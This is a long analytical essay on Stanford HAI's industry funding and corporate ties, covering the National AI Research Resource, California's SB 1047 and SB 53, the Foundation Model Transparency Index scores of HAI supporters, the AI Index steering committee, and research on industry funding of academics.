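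Wald, HAI's executive director, said academia was losing people as well as computing power. He told students in January 2025 that about 70% of PhD candidates in AI go into industry and 20% into academia, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia* (2025). He also complained that AI research had become less transparent and urged the US government to invest in public research.

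HAI's preferred remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US scheme it first proposed in 2019 to give academic researchers computing power and data. A public supply would reduce the need to ask companies for favors, but ITPro Today reported that large technology companies had contributed computing resources to NAIRR, including one donation worth $20 million. The scheme could still weaken any single company's influence over researchers if a public body decides who gets the computing time.

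The federal government has cut research funding. Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, responded in July 2025 that partnerships between universities, government and industry "have always been essential" to useful innovation. HAI presented its grants as help for researchers losing federal money. It also advertised up to $100,000 in Google Cloud credits per project, generally more than Google offers through its own university programs. HAI's leaders wrote of "expanding industry partnerships" in their letter for the *HAI Annual Report 2025*. The grants help these researchers, but they also replace some public money with private money at a time when academics have fewer alternatives.

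The 2026 merger is likely to raise HAI's costs. Landay wants research teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers and data scientists, where a traditional laboratory might have five. Li said in the same Stanford HAI interview that the goal "isn't simply to keep pace with industry" but to do rigorous and open research. Hennessy said the advisory council would offer outside perspectives and help "identify and secure the resources" that HAI needs. The council therefore helps raise funds as well as giving advice, so HAI's leaders have a reason to keep council members happy.

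Etchemendy replied that income from five kinds of source would keep HAI from depending on any one of them. This range of sources does protect HAI if a single donor stops giving, but it helps less if many donors dislike the same thing. For example, a proposal to make developers pay for harm that their models cause might worry Google, IBM and several venture capitalists at once. Banks and other companies that buy AI might welcome it, so HAI's many members from outside the AI industry offer some protection. Federal money, which should have been the source most independent of companies, supplies very little of HAI's income.

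According to the Tech Transparency Project, the AI Now Institute started with money from Microsoft Research, Google and DeepMind but, unlike HAI, later stopped taking money from large technology companies, and it has become increasingly critical of their efforts to influence AI policy. Refusing the money may have freed its researchers to speak, but it is equally possible that researchers who were already growing more critical no longer wanted it.

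Public criticism from within Stanford is some evidence against widespread fear of speaking out. Angèle Christin, an HAI senior fellow, signed the Critical AI manifesto, as did Stanford postdocs and PhD students, who have less job security. Alkhatib criticized a professor in his own research group by name. But people who stay silent to protect their funding leave no record, so these examples cannot show how many do.

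### Gaining credibility from Stanford

Companies may gain from HAI even if they never influence its research. An executive who appears beside Stanford professors looks more like a responsible expert and less like a lobbyist. When HAI began, it was open about wanting close relationships with companies. HIT Consultant reported that it planned to work with them to create "a community of advocates and partners at the highest level".

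The MIT Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that five technology companies had founded in 2016, and Ochigame saw there how an academic name can help companies. In late 2018 the partnership's staff drafted advice for California's courts on software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software, but the draft set minimum requirements for using it. One of the colleagues warned that the presence of MIT and civil liberties groups served "a legitimating function". After these objections, the staff added a note that many experts thought nobody should be jailed on a risk score alone. Even Ito, who kept the lab in the partnership, complained privately that it watered down his group's advice.

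Academics founded and run HAI, whereas companies founded the Partnership on AI and academics joined it. A company that joins HAI cannot rewrite the institute's policy papers, but it can still benefit from the association, and it may benefit more because HAI is more independent than the partnership was.

The most specific recent criticism of HAI's industry ties concerns a closed discussion of AI in Washington. In February 2024 Ro Khanna, a member of Congress whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, invited 22 academics to the meeting, wanting "objectivity" as an alternative to advice from technology executives. The Tech Transparency Project found that 15 of the 22 had ties to large technology companies. Khanna had not disclosed these ties. Four of the 15 had posts at HAI: Li, Brynjolfsson, Reich and the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

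Some of these ties were substantial. Li had been chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, Ng had co-founded an AI research team at Google, and Brynjolfsson's lab had received money from Google. Other ties were slight. The only one given for Reich was his work at HAI, and another academic was listed because she had been a visiting researcher at Microsoft in 2016. The Tech Transparency Project accepted that many of the guests were respected experts and that some had criticized the industry. Its count is therefore a better argument for disclosing the ties than for ignoring the guests' advice.

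HAI replies that it is neutral and does no advocacy. Its own publications contradict this, at least in the usual sense of "advocacy". In the *2024 HAI Annual Report* (2025), Wald wrote that HAI had "envisioned and championed" the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law. HAI's fundraising document *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI* credits its leaders with championing the scheme and gathering support for it from technology companies. On its support page, HAI tells donors that it aims to "effect actual policy changes".

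HAI might mean only that it stays out of elections and does not lobby for its funders. Many universities promote public spending on research, and this campaign would help academics everywhere. But HAI is not neutral about a bill it campaigns for, and it would be more believable if it said which kinds of advocacy it avoids.

Even strict neutrality would not answer the argument about credibility, because companies gain more from an institute that officials consider neutral than from one they consider partisan. When Reich quoted the fundraising policy in reply to the Tech Transparency Project, he addressed whether donors could restrict his work. People who heard about Khanna's meeting did not know of his guests' ties, which is a simpler problem. HAI could reduce it without giving up any money by listing relevant donors and company roles whenever its scholars advise officials.

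## Evidence on whether the ties have shaped HAI's work

If funders shape HAI's work, HAI should go easy on them in its research and recommend policies that profit them. If it is as independent as it claims, it should sometimes publish findings that embarrass its funders or recommend policies that cost them money. But HAI and its funders may want the same thing for different reasons. Professors need computing power and cloud companies sell it, so a plan to give professors more of it would suit both, even if no company had ever funded HAI. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where their interests diverge.

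### The National AI Research Resource

In March 2020, HAI argued for what became the NAIRR in an open letter to the president and Congress, co-signed by the leaders of 22 universities. According to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020), AWS, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported the idea, as did Stanford and several nonprofits. In January 2021, Congress set up a task force to plan the scheme, and Li became a member.

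That October, HAI published a detailed blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021). It disclosed that HAI received money and cloud computing support from AI21 Labs, AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS, Google and Microsoft run the three largest commercial clouds. The blueprint also disclosed that Stanford and co-author Russell Wald had both lobbied for the task force. It stated that no donor had any part in the research, although staff of IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI gave feedback at a workshop.

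The same month, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organizations that study the harms of AI, urged the task force to reconsider the idea. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply computing on this scale for years to come. They said a scheme meant to free academics from those companies would therefore give the companies public money, spread the use of their tools and make the companies harder to regulate. They cited Etchemendy, who had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be a "huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. They wanted the money spent instead on scholarships, research in fields such as law and history, and giving the public more control over AI.

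The blueprint's figures did not favor the cloud companies. Ho and colleagues compared the cost of renting from AWS with that of owning a machine like Summit, a $200 million government supercomputer. With a 10% discount, AWS could cost 7.5 times as much over five years of constant use, and 2.8 times as much if demand rose and fell sharply. AWS would have had to cut its prices by 88% to compete in the long run. The comparison may have left out some of the costs of running a public machine, but they would not easily close so wide a gap.

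Ho and colleagues recommended that the government buy commercial cloud credits at first, because researchers could use them quickly and already knew the software, while testing a publicly owned system as a possible long-term replacement. Cloud companies would gain from the credits but could lose business to a public system. After the task force reported, Wald complained in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure National AI Research Resource* that the task force had not been clear enough about computing options, and repeated that federal machines in continuous use would be about seven times cheaper than cloud credits.

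This is good evidence that donors did not control the analysis, but weaker evidence about the choice of policy. Ho and colleagues acknowledged the worry about large companies and conceded that the scheme would "not categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power" in the industry, but left antitrust to other proposals. They also suggested that representatives of technology companies should eventually help govern the resource. HAI, whose professors needed the computing, gave little attention to AI Now's deeper question of whether the public would gain more from spending the money on something else.

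The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported that AI Now's Sarah Myers West was still skeptical that April. In August 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations center. Stanford CRFM, Stanford RegLab and Stanford HAI have asked the federal government to "establish and fund" the resource in full. How much cloud companies earn from it will depend on how much computing the government rents rather than owns.

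### Li and California's AI laws

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill aimed at developers of the most expensive AI models. It would have required them to guard against catastrophic misuse and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused grave harm. Li criticized the bill in *Fortune* that August. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from releasing models openly, which would hurt academics who rely on open models. Wiener had already addressed part of her objection by amending the bill so that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

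Li's company, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. This gave her a financial reason to oppose the bill, or at least not to support it. But the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and World Labs, which announced total funding of $230 million in September 2024, was probably too small to be affected soon. Its investors also disagreed about the bill. They included Reid Hoffman, a prominent HAI donor, but also Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who publicly supported it.

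Li wrote her article as an individual, which HAI's neutrality rules allow. Stuart Russell, whom HAI had named a distinguished fellow some years earlier, supported the bill. But Li was co-director of HAI at the time, and few legislators would have read her article as a private citizen's view. The episode reveals more about how hard it is to lead a neutral institute and a startup at once than about HAI's research.

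Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked Li to help lead a group of experts advising on what California should do instead. The other leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley who had spent many years at Microsoft, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had been on HAI's advisory council in 2020. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside experts be able to test models. It cited tobacco and oil companies as examples of businesses that hid harms they knew about.

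Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its special liability for harm. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while some industry groups opposed it.

A critic can say that Li helped defeat the bill investors feared and then helped design one that companies could accept. A defender can say that California had no such law before the report and now has one, with duties that some companies would not have accepted voluntarily. Both accounts fit the facts. Li was willing to recommend binding rules, though milder ones than those her investor had fought. Her article gives academic reasons for preferring milder rules, and she could have had those reasons without any investor.

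### How HAI's supporters score on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a more direct test because it ranks companies by name, including several that have supported HAI. Researchers at HAI's CRFM produce it with colleagues at other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 concern its use after release. Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, so a company that reports very high carbon emissions still gets the point for reporting them.

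Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Company | Named as HAI supporter in 2021 | Wrote its own report in 2025 | Score in 2023 | Score in 2025 |
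|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | – | 95 |
| Writer | No | Yes | – | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | 25 | 66 |
| Anthropic | No | No | 36 | 46 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 40 | 41 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | 12 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – | 32 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 54 | 31 |
| Alibaba | No | No | – | 26 |
| Mistral | No | No | – | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | No | – | 14 |
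| xAI | No | No | – | 14 |

*A dash means that the company was not scored that year. "No" in the second column means only that the 2021 blueprint did not name the company.*

The five supporters averaged 55 points in 2025 and the other eight averaged 32. Differences in participation could explain most of this gap without favoritism. All five supporters wrote their own reports, but only two of the other eight did, and a company that writes its own report can reveal things that no outsider could find. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the supporters averaged 55 and the other two averaged 52. Companies close to HAI may be more willing to answer its researchers' questions, which would raise their scores without any bias in the scoring.

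The 2023 results are harder to explain by favoritism. Amazon, a founding member of HAI, got 12 points, the lowest score in the index's history, and AI21 Labs also scored low. Meta, which was not among the named supporters, came first.

Two of the high scorers in 2025 have ties to Stanford. IBM, whose SEAMS fee supports a group that includes Percy Liang, a co-author of the index, received the highest score ever. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) explains that IBM was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and the only one to let outside parties such as auditors see the data. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask for this information. AI21 Labs gained 19 points by responding to its first score, more than any other company. Its co-founder Yoav Shoham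 is an emeritus professor at Stanford, and Wan and colleagues thank him as one of their contacts at the company. A gain that large could reflect the company's diligence or favorable treatment by the researchers. The researchers publish the companies' reports, so readers can check whether the disclosures justify the scores.

Microsoft submitted a report for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) but declined to the next year and is missing from the 2025 ranking. The researchers scored six other companies that submitted nothing, choosing them for their technical importance or to cover China, Europe and image models. They left out Microsoft, which has supported HAI, along with Apple and Nvidia, which had also declined. Nothing suggests that they omitted Microsoft as a favor, but a fixed rule for including companies that decline would rule that out.

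The researchers disclose their personal ties in the index. Liang consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, an AI company. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Such ties are common in the field.

HAI published the article, with its unflattering results, on its own website. In it, Liang and his co-authors criticized Meta for releasing no technical report on its Llama 4 model and Google for publishing its documentation of Gemini 2.5 late. Hennessy was still chairman of Google's parent company that year. Liang and his co-authors also called the subjects on which companies reveal least "ripe for policy intervention". One co-author, Rishi Bommasani, had helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and the team matched some of its indicators to the EU's new rules on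 training data.

HAI's researchers do embarrass its supporters, and some help write rules that bind those companies. But transparency is a fairly mild demand, since a company can fully meet CRFM's criteria without changing the product it sells. It falls short of the legal restrictions that, in Ochigame's account, companies most want to avoid.

### Who oversees the AI Index

HAI's yearly AI Index has closer formal links to companies. Stanford HAI lists 17 people on the Index's steering committee, most of them academics or HAI staff. James Manyika of Google is a member, and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce's research division, is co-chair. Jack Clark was co-chair from 2019 to 2024 and co-founded Anthropic during that time. The list describes Shoham only as an emeritus professor and does not mention AI21 Labs. It also omits two other members' work for companies, Juan Carlos Niebles's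 for Salesforce and Terah Lyons's for JPMorgan Chase.

Companies have helped fund and direct the AI Index. The 2021 edition listed Google, OpenAI, McKinsey and AI21 Labs among its supporters. The report also relies on companies for data, including McKinsey's surveys of how businesses use AI and LinkedIn's figures on hiring. This reliance may affect the report more than the committee does. Companies collect much more data on investment, adoption and model performance than on people harmed by AI. A report that accurately presents the available data will therefore cover growth more than harm, even if no one intends it to.

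The AI Index's content does not read like promotion. It has tracked harmful incidents and the carbon emissions from training AI models. In November 2026, Stanford HAI introduced its latest findings by reporting that public sentiment and the effects on workers were more uneven than earlier evidence had suggested, even as investment in AI passed $1 trillion. However, outsiders cannot see which charts the committee considered and dropped.

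### Research on industry funding of academics

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) studied Stanford's computer science department, but not HAI. They compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had paid for academic research partly to look responsible and to draw attention away from the dangers of smoking. They then searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards, grants and jobs from 14 technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM.

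Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52%) had received research money directly from one of the companies. Counting past jobs and support during graduate study or postdoctoral work raised the share to 84%. Of the 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding was known, 58% had received direct funding and all but one had some financial tie.

At Stanford, 20 professors had received direct funding, 16 had not, and 25 gave too little information to tell. Excluding the unknown cases, the share who had received funding is 56%, but the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 74%. Of the 11 Stanford professors who had published on AI ethics, six had received company money, two had not, and three were unknown.

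These numbers show that company money was common, but not what effect it had, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They acknowledge that they cannot prove companies intended to influence academics. Historians could prove this of tobacco companies only because lawsuits had forced those companies to release internal documents. The figures also offer little support for the idea that companies single out ethicists, since 58% of professors working on AI in general received company money, the same share as among those who wrote about its ethics. The companies may simply have been funding AI research and prominent people at famous universities. The study also counts a single award early in a career the same as years of steady support.

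Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). They examined studies of social media in leading scientific journals and found that half had authors with disclosable ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these ties did not appear in the published articles. Researchers with industry ties also focused less on the effects of the platforms' own features. HAI's critics would expect this pattern, and it appeared without any sign that companies had dictated results. Funding may lead researchers to avoid awkward questions, or companies may prefer to work with researchers who were never going to ask them.

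To tell whether company funding has shaped research at HAI, someone would need to know what professors worked on before and after a company paid them, and which proposals found no sponsor. HAI does not publish which companies funded particular projects or which proposals failed.
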